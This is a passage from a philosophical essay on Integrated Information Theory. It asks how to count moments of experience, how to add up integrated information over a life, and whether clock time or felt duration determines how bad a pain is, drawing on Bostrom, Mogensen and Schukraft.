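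Comolatti and colleagues agree that the flow of time needs an explanation, but they don't add it to the list because some altered states lack it. Their model accounts well for the order of events inside one experience. If the beats are half a second apart, three of them span a second, and a row of 34 units with a grain of 30 milliseconds could hold them all. The beats would then be parts of one structure, and a longer stretch could contain two of them along with the noise in between. To cover several timescales at once, they suggest parallel rows at different levels of the brain, but they haven't modelled this.

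The model does less to explain what connects one experience to the next. Comolatti and colleagues now write that a new structure arises, in principle, at every micro update, and that neighbouring structures are identical or nearly so. Experience would therefore change gradually. But the relations in a cause-effect structure exist only among parts of a single state, so none of them connects one structure to the next. IIT's proponents could reply that nobody ever experiences the connection between two experiences. At the fourth note, the listener has a present experience that includes the earlier notes, and that may be all there is to the feeling of continuity. This position is consistent, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks the stream of experience itself is continuous from the subject's point of view.

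The revised picture also changes the number of experiences per second. Separate windows of 30 milliseconds would give about 33. If there is a new experience at every micro update, the number depends on how short a micro update is. Comolatti and colleagues give a picosecond as an example, which would mean a trillion experiences per second.

### Three rules for counting

Suppose a complex has a τ of 100 micro updates, each update lasts one millisecond, and the complex stays in the same state for one second. Writings by IIT's proponents and commentators support three different counts of the moments of experience in that second.

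| Rule | What counts as one experience | Number in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Window rule | Each 100-millisecond window, laid end to end | 10 |
| Update rule | The complex's state at each micro update | 1,000 |
| Change rule | Each new state, however long it lasts | 1 |

The window rule fits both Tononi and Koch's snapshots and a description by Barrett and colleagues, who write that each experience has its own patch of space and window of time, and that together these fill space and time without overlaps or gaps.

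The update rule follows from how Marshall and colleagues define a macro state. The state at update 500 covers updates 401 to 500, and the state at update 501 covers updates 402 to 501. Each is a complete state from which a theorist can calculate φ_s and the whole cause-effect structure. If a complex in a state is enough for an experience, there is one experience at update 500 and another at update 501.

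Barrett and colleagues remark that the grid of inactive logic gates would have no further experiences after its first, which supports the change rule. Marshall and colleagues also predict that experience changes only when one of the complex's units changes its macro state.

That prediction does not establish the change rule, because an experience can continue or recur without changing. The remark about the grid is similarly ambiguous. It could mean that the grid's one experience lasts until a gate switches on, or that the experience ends and nothing follows. The second reading would be odd under IIT, because the inactive grid has the same φ_s a minute later and still meets every requirement for consciousness. Tononi wrote in 2015 that a complex can specify its structure even when its state has stopped changing. The better reading is therefore that the grid has one very long experience. Counting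 experiences would then leave out how long they last, so an unchanging pain would count once whether it lasted an hour or a tenth of a second.

The change rule also makes the count depend on the number of units. Suppose each macro unit in a complex changes state ten times per second, independently of the others. A complex with one unit then has ten new states per second. A complex with 1,000 units has 10,000 changes per second, or about ten per micro update in the example, so it almost never stays in the same state for two updates in a row. The change rule then gives nearly the same count as the update rule. Under the change rule, a large brain would have far more experiences per second than a small one with the same grain, because it has more units that can change.

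The rules also differ in how their results change with speed. Suppose the original complex enters a new state once per second, and someone makes it ten times faster in one of two ways. In the idealised case, every micro update takes a tenth of the time and τ stays at 100. In the more realistic case, micro updates take as long as before, because their duration is the same for everything in the universe, and τ drops to 10.

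| Experiences per second | Original | Shorter micro updates | Same micro updates, shorter τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window rule | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Update rule | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Change rule | 1 | 10 | 10 |

On both the window rule and the change rule, the faster complex has ten times as many experiences per second. On the update rule, it has no more than the original if both share the same micro updates, though its experiences would differ more from one to the next. Every complex in the universe would then have the same number of experiences per second while it was conscious, whether it was a snail, a person or a fast emulation on suitable hardware.

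### Which rule keeps experiences from overlapping?

Of the three rules, only the window rule defines each experience by micro updates that no other experience shares. Under the update rule, neighbouring experiences share 99 of their 100 updates. Under the change rule, when a state changes at update 501, the new state covers updates 402 to 501, and all but the last of these also helped to define the old state.

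But the window rule needs a starting point, and the published definitions don't supply one. Suppose a macro unit is on from update 130 to update 170 and off otherwise, and the complex feels pain only while the unit is on. If the windows end at updates 100, 200 and 300, none of them ends while the unit is on, and the complex never feels pain. If they end at 50, 150 and 250, it does. The example has 100 possible starting points, and the choice among them determines which experiences occur as well as when they begin.

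IIT's proponents choose everything else by φ_s, but choosing the windows that way fails in the simplest case. Of all the windows that overlap in time, only the one with the highest φ_s would count. If neither the complex nor its background changes for a second, every window well inside that second has the same φ_s. Tied candidates rule each other out, so none of these windows would count. A steady pain would then involve no experience, except perhaps near its beginning and end.

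Choosing by φ_s would also leave gaps when the state does change. If φ_s peaks in the windows that end at updates 100 and 250, the two experiences cover updates 1 to 100 and 151 to 250. The 50 updates in between are too few for another window of 100. Some other system with a shorter grain might fill the gap, so Barrett and colleagues could still say that substrates of consciousness fill all of time, but the original complex would be unconscious for 50 milliseconds.

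The formal rule for exclusion doesn't require any of this. Marshall and colleagues compare a system only with others that overlap it while the universe is in the same state, never with itself at the next update. As written, the rule prevents simultaneous experiences from sharing units, but not successive experiences from sharing part of their past. A ban on that would have to come from Tononi and Koch's argument about counting causes twice.

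Under the update rule, what a micro unit does at update 50 contributes to every state from update 50 to update 149, so it helps define 100 experiences. The ban on macro units sharing a constituent addresses the same worry about double counting, but those units exist at the same time and contribute to the same φ_s. Successive experiences each have their own φ_s, so sharing micro updates doesn't inflate either value. Prohibiting that sharing would matter only if the values were then added together.

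A defender of the update rule can also say that an experience occupies only the present update, while the 99 earlier ones merely determine the complex's state. Successive experiences then don't overlap. This fits the view that what exists is a structure in the present, but Comolatti and colleagues write that a new experience comes into being at every tick and exists over a short interval, such as 30 milliseconds. If a tick lasts a picosecond, one person would have about 30 billion experiences at any one time, nearly all of them alike.

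IIT's proponents would need a further rule to determine whether a complex with the same structure at two updates has had one experience or two, because the current definitions describe only one state at a time. They identify an experience with its structure, which might be a reason to count identical structures as one experience. But two people with identical structures would presumably have two experiences, which IIT distinguishes by the fact that their complexes share no micro units. That test doesn't settle the count for a single complex at two updates, because its micro units are the same both times.

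## How could integrated information be added up over a life?

Even if we agreed on how many moments make up a life, that number would not give the life's total consciousness, because moments can differ in how much consciousness they contain. Barrett and colleagues write that a value of Φ covers "just one moment in time", and IIT has no rule for combining the values from different moments.

The definitions of Φ don't suggest a rule for adding it up over a life either. *Upper bounds for integrated information* (Zaeemzadeh and Tononi, 2024) describes Φ as how much an entity exists for itself.

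Whether it makes sense to add up Φ over time depends on what kind of quantity it is. An electric heater's power is an amount of energy per second, so multiplying it by the running time gives the energy used. But a lake of one cubic kilometre that lasts a century never holds a hundred cubic kilometres of water. If Φ is how much of a conscious being exists, it looks more like volume than power. One can still multiply a volume by a time, but one needs a reason beyond the definition of volume.

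### Three ways to combine the readings

Let *T* be the length of a life in seconds, *N* the number of moments in it, and Φ₁, Φ₂ and so on the values at successive moments. The obvious candidates are:

| Rule | Formula | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Integral over clock time | ∫ Φ(*t*) d*t*, from 0 to *T* | Φ × seconds |
| Sum over moments | Φ₁ + Φ₂ + … + Φ_*N* | Φ |
| Mean | the integral divided by *T*, or the sum divided by *N* | Φ |

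Unless another rule is named, the figures below use the window rule for *N*, in which each grain counts as one moment and the grains lie end to end. If each grain lasts *g* seconds, the sum of Φ over these moments is the integral of Φ over time divided by *g*. For example, a system with a constant Φ of 5 and a grain of 100 milliseconds accumulates 50 units of Φ per second.

That figure would be a rate of integrated information, which is roughly what "experience per second" seems to require. Nobody appears to have published such a rate, or a Φ summed over time. Barrett and colleagues come closest. They propose taking many readings of Φ over a period and using the mean as a measure of the "intensity" of consciousness. They would combine it with measures of how much the contents of consciousness vary over the period and how complex their structure is. They don't need a total because they aim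 to describe a condition such as wakefulness or dreamless sleep.

The mean can be taken over clock time or over moments, and the two results can differ if the grain changes. Suppose a system spends half a minute with a grain of 100 milliseconds and a Φ of 10, then half a minute with a grain of 50 milliseconds and a Φ of 40. Its mean Φ over clock time is 25. Its mean Φ over moments is 30, because the second half-minute contains twice as many moments as the first.

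The choice between the integral and the sum is partly the earlier choice between counting rules. The update rule counts every micro update as a moment. If micro updates last equally long everywhere, the sum is the integral divided by a constant, so both rank all lives in the same order. The rankings can differ only if a moment lasts longer in some minds than in others.

### Does a Φ of 20 equal two of 10?

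Both the integral and the sum treat one moment with a Φ of 20 as equal to two moments with a Φ of 10 each, but nothing in the definition of Φ justifies that. *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* (2019) remarks that the theory's main papers are "somewhat silent" about what they mean by the quantity of an experience. Calling Φ a degree of existence doesn't justify adding moments this way either, because someone could agree that one moment exists to a higher degree than another without agreeing that two of the lesser moments would equal the greater one.

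Whether we add up Φ or its logarithm can change which life has more consciousness. Suppose one life has two moments, with Φ values of 1,000,000 and 1, and another has two moments with a Φ of 2,000 each. If we add the Φ values, the first life has about 250 times as much consciousness. But if the amount of consciousness in each moment is the base-10 logarithm of Φ, the first life has a total of 6 and the second has about 6.6.

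One argument for simply adding Φ over a lifetime is that Φ is already a sum over one structure, so the same addition could continue across structures. But the distinctions in one structure belong to a single experience, and relations bind them together. No relations bind one moment to the next, so the reason for adding within a moment doesn't carry over to adding across moments.

Simple addition also makes a life's total very sensitive to the size of the complex. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi write that the sums of integrated information can grow "hyper-exponentially" with the number of units. For illustration, suppose Φ grew as fast as the limit on the number of relations, which is about 4.3 billion times higher for six units than for five. One second with six units would then contribute more than 80 years with five, since 80 years is about 2.5 billion seconds. Real systems may fall far short of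 this, because Zaeemzadeh and Tononi prove that distinctions with parts in common can't all reach their maximum together. But if Φ grows even remotely this fast, the total for a life could depend almost entirely on the few moments when the complex was largest.

To isolate the effect of speed, one has to hold Φ fixed.

### Four lives with the same Φ at every moment

Suppose a person lives for 80 years with a grain of 100 milliseconds, and is conscious throughout. A second being goes through the same sequence of states 1,000 times faster, and a third goes through it ten times slower. Everything in them scales uniformly, so the grain scales too. A fourth being spends one year in an unchanging pleasant state. Every moment in all four lives has a Φ of 1, so the sum of Φ equals the number of moments.

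| Life | Length by the clock | Grain | Integral of Φ (Φ × seconds) | Sum of Φ | Mean Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 years | 100 milliseconds | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ | 1 |
| 1,000 times faster | 29 days | 0.1 milliseconds | 2.5 × 10⁶ | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ | 1 |
| Ten times slower | 800 years | 1 second | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ | 1 |
| One unchanging state | 1 year | 100 milliseconds | 3.2 × 10⁷ | 3.2 × 10⁸ | 1 |

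The integral is 10,000 times as large for the slow life as for the fast one, although both contain the same states in the same order. It is also more than twelve times as large for the unchanging year as for the fast life, even though the year contains only one feeling and the fast life contains a childhood, an education and an old age, with all the thoughts and feelings of the original. Anyone who finds this ranking absurd has a reason to reject the integral, at least as a measure of how much a life contains.

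The sum is the same for the first three lives, and one eightieth as large for the unchanging year. Speed doesn't affect the sum, because the fast being's moments are shorter in the same proportion as its life.

The mean is the same for all four lives, and it would be the same for a life of one afternoon. It also falls when a period of lower Φ is added. If the person lives another ten years with a Φ of 0.5, the mean drops from 1 to about 0.94, even though the first 80 years are unchanged. The mean is fine as a measure of intensity, but it would be a strange way to decide which lives contain more experience.

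The entry for the unchanging year depends not only on the formula but also on how moments are counted and which version of φ_s is used. The change rule counts only new states, so the year contains one moment instead of 316 million. The revised φ_s penalises systems that are too predictable, so it's doubtful that such a year could have a grain of 100 milliseconds.

The reason is that a state likely to last a year is almost certain to survive the next tenth of a second. This explanation follows from the published formulas but is not a claim in the literature. The single forgetful unit has a best step length of 0.717 × *T*, where *T* is the time over which it forgets its starting state. To stay in one state for a year on average, it needs a *T* of six months. Its revised φ_s is then only about 0.000000005 over 100 milliseconds but about 0.43 over 4.3 months, so its grain is 4.3 months and the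 year contains about three moments. Holding the unit in place from outside wouldn't help, because that would make its next state even more certain.

A complex with many units might behave differently. But if the result holds more widely, a long unchanging experience consists of a few very long moments, so freezing a machine in one good state wouldn't give it many pleasant moments. Under the older φ_s, however, a reliable system could keep its short grain, and the figure in the table would still hold.

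### Do identical moments add anything?

Suppose instead that the year consists of one pleasant minute repeated exactly, about 526,000 times. With a grain of 100 milliseconds, the minute has 600 moments. The sum over moments is the same as for the unchanging year in the table, but someone might object that the year contains only 600 different experiences and that repeating them adds nothing.

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, considers this kind of objection for copies in different places. If two brains are in exactly the same conscious state, there are two experiences that feel the same on the view he calls Duplication, but only one experience on Unification, with each brain providing a basis for it.

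He argues for Duplication partly from its ethical consequences. Suppose someone could make an exact copy of a brain in severe pain. Under Unification, the copy would add no pain, so a hedonist, at least, would have no objection to making it. The universe may be infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain almost certainly occurs somewhere, whatever anyone does. Unification would then imply that nobody can ever cause any pain or pleasure.

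Bostrom also argues that Unification would undermine scientific evidence. Scientists measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some observers have the experience of reading 3.1 kelvin because their instruments are faulty or they are deluded. Normally, a reading of 2.7 counts as evidence because readings of 3.1 would be rare if the true temperature were 2.7. Under Unification, each possible experience occurs exactly once, so neither reading is rarer and a reading of 2.7 is no longer evidence of the true temperature.

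These arguments don't refute Unification outright. A supporter could say that how wrong torture is depends on how many brains are in pain rather than how many pains there are. Bostrom grants that there might be other ways of avoiding the bad consequences but finds them less natural. He found only one philosopher, Arnold Zuboff, who had explicitly defended Unification, and Zuboff used it to argue that all conscious life belongs to a single person.

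Bostrom mainly discusses copies that exist at the same time, but he mentions earlier occurrences too. If Unification were true, he writes, a brain might start to produce experience at 10:32 pm and stop at 10:34 pm, when it enters a series of states that some other brain has already gone through. If it's absurd for a pain not to count because the same pain occurred in another galaxy a million years ago, it's at least as absurd for it not to count because it occurred in the same brain a minute ago. The repeating minute should therefore count each time. Likewise, if the beings who live the first three lives in the table all exist, there are three lives' worth of experience, even though they share every state.

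Bostrom's argument helps less with the state that never changes. Under Duplication, two occurrences make two experiences, but this leaves open whether a state that persists has occurred once or many times. His test for telling two minds apart doesn't help either. He imagines slicing every wire of a computer lengthwise, and concludes that there are two minds once an insulator separates the halves, because each half could then go on computing if the other received different inputs. Successive moments of one brain always fail this test, since a change to the earlier moment would usually change the later one, yet nobody concludes that a whole life is one experience.

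Even if repeated moments are separate experiences, their value could still fall with repetition. Boredom is the most familiar reason, but it doesn't apply to exact repetitions because it changes a person's state. The thousandth run of the minute feels as fresh as the first, since any trace of the earlier runs would make it a different minute. The remaining reason is that variety might make a life better even when its subject can't notice the difference. This view is somewhat plausible for pleasures but much less so for pains, since few people would accept that the second of two identical minutes of agony is any less bad than the first.

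### The most per state or the most per second

So far the grain has been taken as given, but the rule that selects it creates a further difficulty for adding up moments. The next two results are derived from IIT's definitions, and IIT's proponents have not claimed them.

Suppose a system's two highest values of φ_s are 1.0 at a grain of 1 millisecond and 1.1 at a grain of 100 milliseconds, and that Φ would be 5 at either grain. Exclusion selects the longer grain because its φ_s is higher.

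| Grain | φ_s | Moments per second | Sum of Φ per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond (rejected) | 1.0 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 milliseconds (selected) | 1.1 | 10 | 50 |

The selected grain has 10 per cent more φ_s per state and produces a hundredth as many moments. IIT's proponents compare states and not seconds because they hold that "what exists is what exists the most", as Tononi and Boly put it, and φ_s is their measure of how strong a claim a candidate has to existence. The finer grain also cannot exist alongside the coarser one, according to *Only what exists can cause*, because that would multiply the same causal power "for free". On this view, the thousand short moments do not exist, so they cannot be added up.

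A serious drawback of selecting the grain with the most φ_s per second is that a unit could have no definite grain in continuous time. For the unit that keeps its state with a probability of 0.99 at each micro update, the revised φ_s per update is 0.0145 at a grain of one update and 0.0120 at a grain of 35, so this rule would select the shorter grain. In continuous time, φ_s per second keeps rising as the step gets shorter, without ever reaching its limit, so no step length would be the best. The rule that compares states does give this unit a definite grain.

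So the selection rule makes sense as part of a theory of what exists. It isn't meant to find the grain with the most experience, and it often doesn't if experience is summed over moments. If an engineer improves the long-range connections in the system above, raising its φ_s at 100 milliseconds from 0.9 to 1.1 without changing anything else, the rule selects the 100-millisecond grain instead of the 1-millisecond grain. The system is then more unified by IIT's own measure, but it has 99 per cent fewer moments. If the system is happy and the sum over moments is what counts, the engineer has done it great harm.

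### When two grains nearly tie

The same example becomes more troubling if the two values of φ_s are almost equal.

| | φ_s at 1 millisecond | φ_s at 100 milliseconds | Selected grain | Moments per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a tiny change | 1.0000 | 1.0001 | 100 milliseconds | 10 |
| After it | 1.0001 | 1.0000 | 1 millisecond | 1,000 |

A slight change in temperature might alter φ_s by one part in ten thousand. The system's behaviour would hardly change, and if it could talk, it would presumably say the same things. Yet under the window rule, it would have a hundred times as many moments.

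Nobody knows how common near ties are. But φ_s is not inherently higher for fast or slow processes, and the forgetful unit reaches the same maximum at any speed. If fast and slow descriptions of the same matter have similar causal structures, their φ_s values may therefore be close, and small details will determine which is higher.

The grain can also change from one state to the next, because φ_s is calculated for a system in a particular state. Suppose a person spends nine tenths of their time at the 100-millisecond grain and one tenth at the 1-millisecond grain. They average 109 moments per second, and 92 per cent of their moments occur during the tenth of the time spent at the finer grain. Similarly, if an observer is 90 per cent sure that the grain is 100 milliseconds and thinks it is otherwise 1 millisecond, the less likely grain accounts for 92 per cent of the expected number of moments.

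Near ties between units of different sizes could also change Φ. If six micro units form three macro units instead, the maximum number of distinctions drops from 63 to 7, and the maximum number of relations from about 9 × 10¹⁸ to 127. When noise turns the two-unit system in *Intrinsic cause-effect power* into a single macro unit, the maximum number of distinctions drops from three to one. In a case like this, the integral of Φ over clock time can jump, although a jump in the number of moments doesn't affect it.

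IIT's proponents accept sudden jumps of a related kind. Tononi and Boly imagine a surgeon gradually weakening the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. They predict that at some point a minor change in the traffic across it would suddenly split one consciousness into two. They find this prediction of exclusion intriguing.

Bostrom argues that the quantity of experience declines smoothly as a computer's parts become less reliable. He imagines a computer whose parts follow their rules only with a certain probability, but which happens to run a conscious program without a mistake. If the parts are fully reliable, the run produces a conscious mind. If they behave completely at random, it produces none, even if by luck they go through the same states. Bostrom finds it implausible that a slight change in reliability somewhere in between could determine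 whether there is a mind, so he concludes that a run might produce 0.85 of one. The experience would feel no different, but there would be less of it, in the same sense in which there is less pain when one person has a certain pain than when two people do.

If Bostrom is right about gradual change, the problem is exclusion, which always selects a single maximum, however small its margin. But his argument assumes that the right program is enough for consciousness, which IIT's proponents deny. They can also point to sudden changes in nature, such as water freezing. That comparison is imperfect, because freezing measurably changes water's density, hardness and heat content, whereas a jump in grain changes the number of moments a hundredfold and perhaps nothing else that anyone could observe.

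One could avoid the jumps by weighting each grain by a smooth function of its φ_s, so that two grains in a near tie each count for about half. This would work mathematically, but it would count experiences that don't exist according to IIT. Someone who wants to keep exclusion and avoid jumps in the count can instead use the update rule, but then speed makes no difference to the count either.

### Why a total of Φ is not a total of welfare

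Because Φ doesn't measure valence, adding ten years of torture to a life would increase both the integral and the sum of Φ over that life. Measuring welfare also requires the valence of each moment, written *v* here, which is negative for unpleasant moments.

*Consciousness Makes Things Matter* (Lee, 2025) argues that consciousness is what makes something a welfare subject, a being for which things can go well or badly. A note in the paper points out that a full theory of welfare also needs a separate function that takes the good and bad things in a subject's life and gives its level of welfare. If IIT is right, it can identify the welfare subjects, but it doesn't supply this function.

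The simplest function ignores the size of Φ and adds up valence over moments: *v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*_*N*. Φ then matters only for whether the system is conscious at all. Another option is to weight each moment's valence by its Φ: *v*₁Φ₁ + *v*₂Φ₂ + … + *v*_*N*Φ_*N*. The choice depends on whether two pains that feel equally intense can differ in how conscious they are. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists this as an open question, along with how the duration of an experience affects its value.

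Weighting by Φ would be reasonable if Φ worked like Bostrom's fractions of a mind, so that a pain with twice the Φ was like the same pain in two people. But a moment can also have a high Φ because it is rich in content. A person with a mild headache who looks out over a city has a detailed experience, most of which has nothing to do with the headache. Multiplying the pain by the Φ of the whole experience would count the headache as worse because of the view.

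One possible repair is to weight a pain by only the part of the structure that corresponds to it. Tononi and Boly suggest that the degree to which something exists within an experience should match the degree to which its part of the structure exists. They don't apply this to welfare. Suppose two subjects have equally unpleasant pains. One has a total Φ of 1,000, of which the pain accounts for 10. The other has a total Φ of 100, of which the pain accounts for 50. The first subject's pain is ten times as important if we weight by total Φ, but the second's is five times as important if we weight by only the Φ that the pain accounts for.

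To use this method, one would have to know which part of the structure is the pain and what makes it unpleasant. IIT's proponents don't know. Tononi and Boly call it "premature" to attempt an account of pain in terms of cause-effect structures, and offer a conjecture instead. They suggest that a burning pain in a fingertip has several components, each with its own substrate in the brain:

- the burning quality, from a tightly connected local group of neurons;
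- its location, from a grid of neurons like those they associate with felt space;
- its lasting character, from a directed grid like those they associate with felt time;
- its personal relevance, from a high-level concept of oneself;
- its negative valence, from a hierarchy of concepts that ends in the concept "bad";
- its aversiveness, from a high-level concept of action.

The conjecture treats the badness of pain as a concept, much like the concept of a face. That may fit a person who judges a pain to be bad, but it is harder to apply to a newborn baby or a fish, which seem able to suffer but may have no such hierarchy of concepts. It also gives no way to measure how bad a pain is, because the part that corresponds to "bad" might have the same integrated information in a faint pain as in an intense one. IIT therefore can't yet determine the sign or the size of *v*.

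The conjecture also creates a risk of double counting when moments are added up. If a pain's lasting character is part of each moment, a 30-millisecond moment can include the feeling that the pain has gone on for a full second. Adding up these felt durations would give about 33 seconds of pain for every second on the clock, because neighbouring moments cover mostly the same stretch of pain. A total has to count each moment once and ignore how long the pain seems to last within it, or else correct for the overlap.

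There may also be no correct way to multiply by time. In *Welfare and felt duration*, Mogensen gives some credence to the idea that neither clock time nor subjective time has fundamental value, and that longer pains are worse for reasons not essentially connected to their length. If so, neither the number of seconds in the integral nor the number of moments in the sum would explain why a longer pain is worse.

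## Is a pain worse if it lasts longer by the clock, or only if more is lived through?

Anyone who thinks a longer pain is worse has to decide which kind of duration counts. Tomasik (2011), in *Sentience and clock speed*, opened an online discussion of this with a passage by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky about an upload, or emulation, that runs 1,000 times faster than the original brain. It watches through a camera as somebody drops a coffee mug, and can finish the morning newspaper and send a few emails while the mug is falling. If this upload and a human are both in pain, Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask, is it more urgent to help the upload, because it lives through more pain for every second of delay? They also ask how long it should spend in prison if it is sentenced to four years. Four years by the clock would be 4,000 years for the upload, whereas four years of its own time would be over in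 a day and a half.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky distinguish subjective time from how long something seems to take. A stimulant can make people feel that more time has passed than has, but it probably has little effect on the speed of the brain's basic computations. They would therefore say that it distorts the perception of time without changing subjective time much.

In 2012, Pablo Stafforini argued that hedonistic utilitarians, who care only about pleasure and pain, should care about which computation runs, not how fast it runs. A faster computer would fit the same amount of pain into less time. Tomasik agreed that if an algorithm for happiness takes 20 steps, running those steps matters equally at any speed. By this reasoning, the emulation that is in pain for one second at a thousand times the brain's speed has as much pain as the brain would in 1,000 seconds.

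### A life replayed at different speeds

Andreas Mogensen rejects this conclusion in *Welfare and felt duration*, which he circulated as a working paper in 2023 and published in *Noûs* in November 2025. He also gives a detailed version of the thought experiment that leads many people to accept it.

Tiny probes record everything that happens in Simone's nervous system from birth to death, down to the molecules. After she dies, engineers use the recordings to simulate her whole life several times. One run takes less than an hour and another takes decades. If a simulation can be conscious, every run contains the same experiences in the same order, and nobody living through one could tell how fast it was going. Many people conclude that all these lives are equally good, at least as far as how they feel is concerned. If that is right, how long Simone's pains last by the clock can't be what makes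 them bad for her.

The intuition also arises without computers. *Subjective Duration* (2013), by Geoffrey Lee (not the Lee who wrote *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*), describes a choice between two hour-long sessions of pain that are equally intense throughout. Just before one of them, something will double the speed of all the neural processing in your brain, so that hour would be just like two ordinary hours of pain from your point of view. Lee thinks the commonsense choice is the session at normal speed.

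In *The Subjective Experience of Time*, Schukraft (2020) argues by analogy with intensity that a pain's felt duration is what matters morally. The same electric shock can hurt one animal more than another, and what matters is how much it hurts, not the voltage. He therefore multiplies a pain's felt intensity by its felt duration. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that species differ in their experience of time in ways that matter morally, and that songbirds and honeybees have 2 to 10 times as many subjective moments per second as humans. These estimates rest partly on how finely animals' senses resolve events in time, which under IIT is weak evidence about the grain. In a short summary of the same research, *The subjective experience of time*, Schukraft calls the area "admittedly quite speculative".

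The analogy supports less than it seems to. A hot pan might touch your hand for a tenth of a second and leave it hurting for an hour. The voltage of the shock corresponds to the tenth of a second, since both describe the stimulus, and how much the shock hurts corresponds to the hour, since both describe the pain. Someone who measures that hour by the clock is therefore already measuring the pain rather than the stimulus. Schukraft needs a further distinction, between how long a pain lasts and how long it feels, and intensity has no obvious counterpart to that, because a pain that feels more intense is more intense.

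Schukraft also expects the experience of time to matter on most theories of welfare. That is plausible if welfare includes pleasure and pain, but if welfare is getting what you want, it is odd to multiply it by how fast you experience time. If you want children and have them, you don't get twice as much of what you wanted because you think twice as fast.

### What it means for a pain to feel long

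Mogensen first separates felt duration from judged duration, which is how long someone believes an experience lasted. If you are in pain for six minutes but believe, both at the time and ever after, that it lasted five, the mistake makes you no better off. So if subjective duration matters for welfare, it has to be felt duration, the conscious experience of time passing at a certain rate.

Some evidence suggests that how fast time seems to pass can vary independently of how long people judge things to last. Mogensen reports that people with depression often feel that time passes slowly, but their estimates of duration don't differ significantly from other people's. For sounds of up to half a minute, how fast time seems to pass is unrelated to how long people judge the sound to be. Most published research on time perception measures only judged duration, so much of it doesn't bear on welfare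 in the way one might hope.

Felt duration is also hard to compare between minds. When people report that time is dragging, they mean that it seems to pass more slowly than it usually does for them. For a hummingbird or a fast emulation in its normal state, time presumably seems to pass neither quickly nor slowly. Mogensen therefore looks for what changes in a person's mind when time seems to slow down, and asks whether its normal level might differ between kinds of mind. Once we know what changes, we can ask whether we care about it.

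The answer would affect ordinary people too, because time seems to pass more slowly when we are in pain than when we feel good. If felt duration were the right measure, an hour of suffering would contain more experience than an hour of equally intense happiness. That would explain why some philosophers think the suffering outweighs the happiness, which otherwise looks like an asymmetry with no deeper reason behind it.

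### If felt duration is the speed of thought

A student lost his steering at 60 miles per hour. The car took a few seconds to stop, but it seemed to him like five minutes. Phillips (2013) explains such cases in *Perceiving the Passing of Time* by proposing that we perceive how long events last relative to our own stream of thoughts and other mental activity. When thoughts race, more of them occur before the car stops, so the time seems longer.

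Mogensen finds this plausible as an account of felt duration, but he thinks it makes felt duration irrelevant to how bad a pain is. Suppose two people have equally intense toothache for a minute, and one of them thinks faster relative to surrounding events. The faster thinking does not seem to make the toothache worse. Racing thoughts might make the pain more intense by causing dread or drawing attention to the tooth, but the question is what duration adds when intensity stays the same.

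One might object that speed of thought may sound unimportant only because we don't recognise it as felt duration. A description of pain in terms of neurons would also sound unimportant, even if pain is nothing more than neurons firing. Mogensen replies that whether pain is just neural activity is controversial, and that the cases differ anyway. A neural description leaves out how pain feels, whereas this account describes felt duration in terms of conscious thoughts, which we know from our own experience.

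A fast emulation gives another reason to agree with him. Suppose it has a headache while a camera shows it a street where everyone is barely moving. Its thoughts far outpace what it sees, so by this account the headache feels very long. If the live picture is replaced with a film of the street running 1,000 times faster, people seem to walk at a normal pace and the headache no longer feels unusually long. If this felt length were the right measure of pain, and the headache stayed equally intense, one could relieve nearly all of a fast mind's suffering by speeding up the video it watches. *The Subject in Subjective Time*, Anima International's draft paper on adding up wellbeing, proposes measuring subjective time by how fast a mind works compared with what reaches it from outside, and seems open to the same objection.

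### If felt duration is a number of frames

The speed of thought doesn't explain why some animals see much finer detail in time than others. People in frightening free falls report that time slows down, but experimenters found they don't see rapid events any more sharply. Mogensen therefore also considers the philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme's theory of felt duration. She holds that experience consists of discrete frames, each of which feels like one unit of time, so a pain that takes up more frames feels longer. The evidence for frames is disputed, but we can suppose she is right.

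The simplest reason to think that more frames make a pain worse is that a frame of pain is the basic unit of pain, so more frames are more pain. Mogensen objects that a mind with a continuous stream of experience seems possible. Such a mind might have no definite number of frames of pain in a minute, infinitely many, or one for each unbroken stretch of consciousness. If it has one per stretch, eight hours of agony in a single stretch would be no worse than one second of it. The change rule for counting moments has a similar result, because under it an unchanging pain counts once however long it lasts.

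Mogensen suggests two other reasons why more frames might be worse, and both need extra assumptions. One is that shorter frames preserve peaks in intensity that longer frames would average out. Suppose a pain's badness is the square of its intensity, and the intensity alternates between 2 and 8. If someone feels each swing, the pain's average badness is (4 + 64) / 2 = 34. If their frames blend the swings, they feel a steady 5, and the badness is 25. Some philosophers think that badness rises faster than intensity, but it's a guess that long frames average intensity. Even if they do, a pain that never varies would be equally bad however many frames it had.

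The other reason assumes that consciousness flickers. A percept of pain might last *x* milliseconds, followed by *y* milliseconds of unconsciousness, too brief for anyone to notice. When time slows down, more percepts fit into each second and the gaps shrink, so more of the second contains pain. This would make the pain worse, but only until the gaps had closed. At that point the pain fills all of the time instead of *x* / (*x* + *y*) of it, so it can increase by a factor of at most

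1 + *y* / *x*.

| Percept (*x*) | Gap (*y*) | Largest possible increase |
|---|---|---|
| 90 milliseconds | 10 milliseconds | 1.1 times |
| 40 milliseconds | 60 milliseconds | 2.5 times |
| 0.1 milliseconds | 99.9 milliseconds | 1,000 times |

A thousandfold speed-up would make a second of pain 1,000 times worse only if people were conscious for just a thousandth of their waking lives. The proposal also assumes that percepts stay the same length when they come faster. If they shrink in proportion, pain fills the same share of each second as before and is no worse.

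Mogensen's main point is that this explanation doesn't show that subjective duration makes a pain worse, even if all its assumptions are true. The pain would still be worse because it fills more time by the clock. We would simply have overestimated how much time it filled because we didn't know about the gaps.

This reply fails for one version, in which percepts take no time at all. Then *x* is zero and the cap disappears. Even a lifetime of torture would contain only instants of pain, not seconds of it. A supporter of clock time would have to count the instants, and would then no longer be measuring pain by the clock. But nothing in the evidence for frames suggests that percepts are instantaneous in this sense.

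### Does a stretch of experience have a felt length at all?

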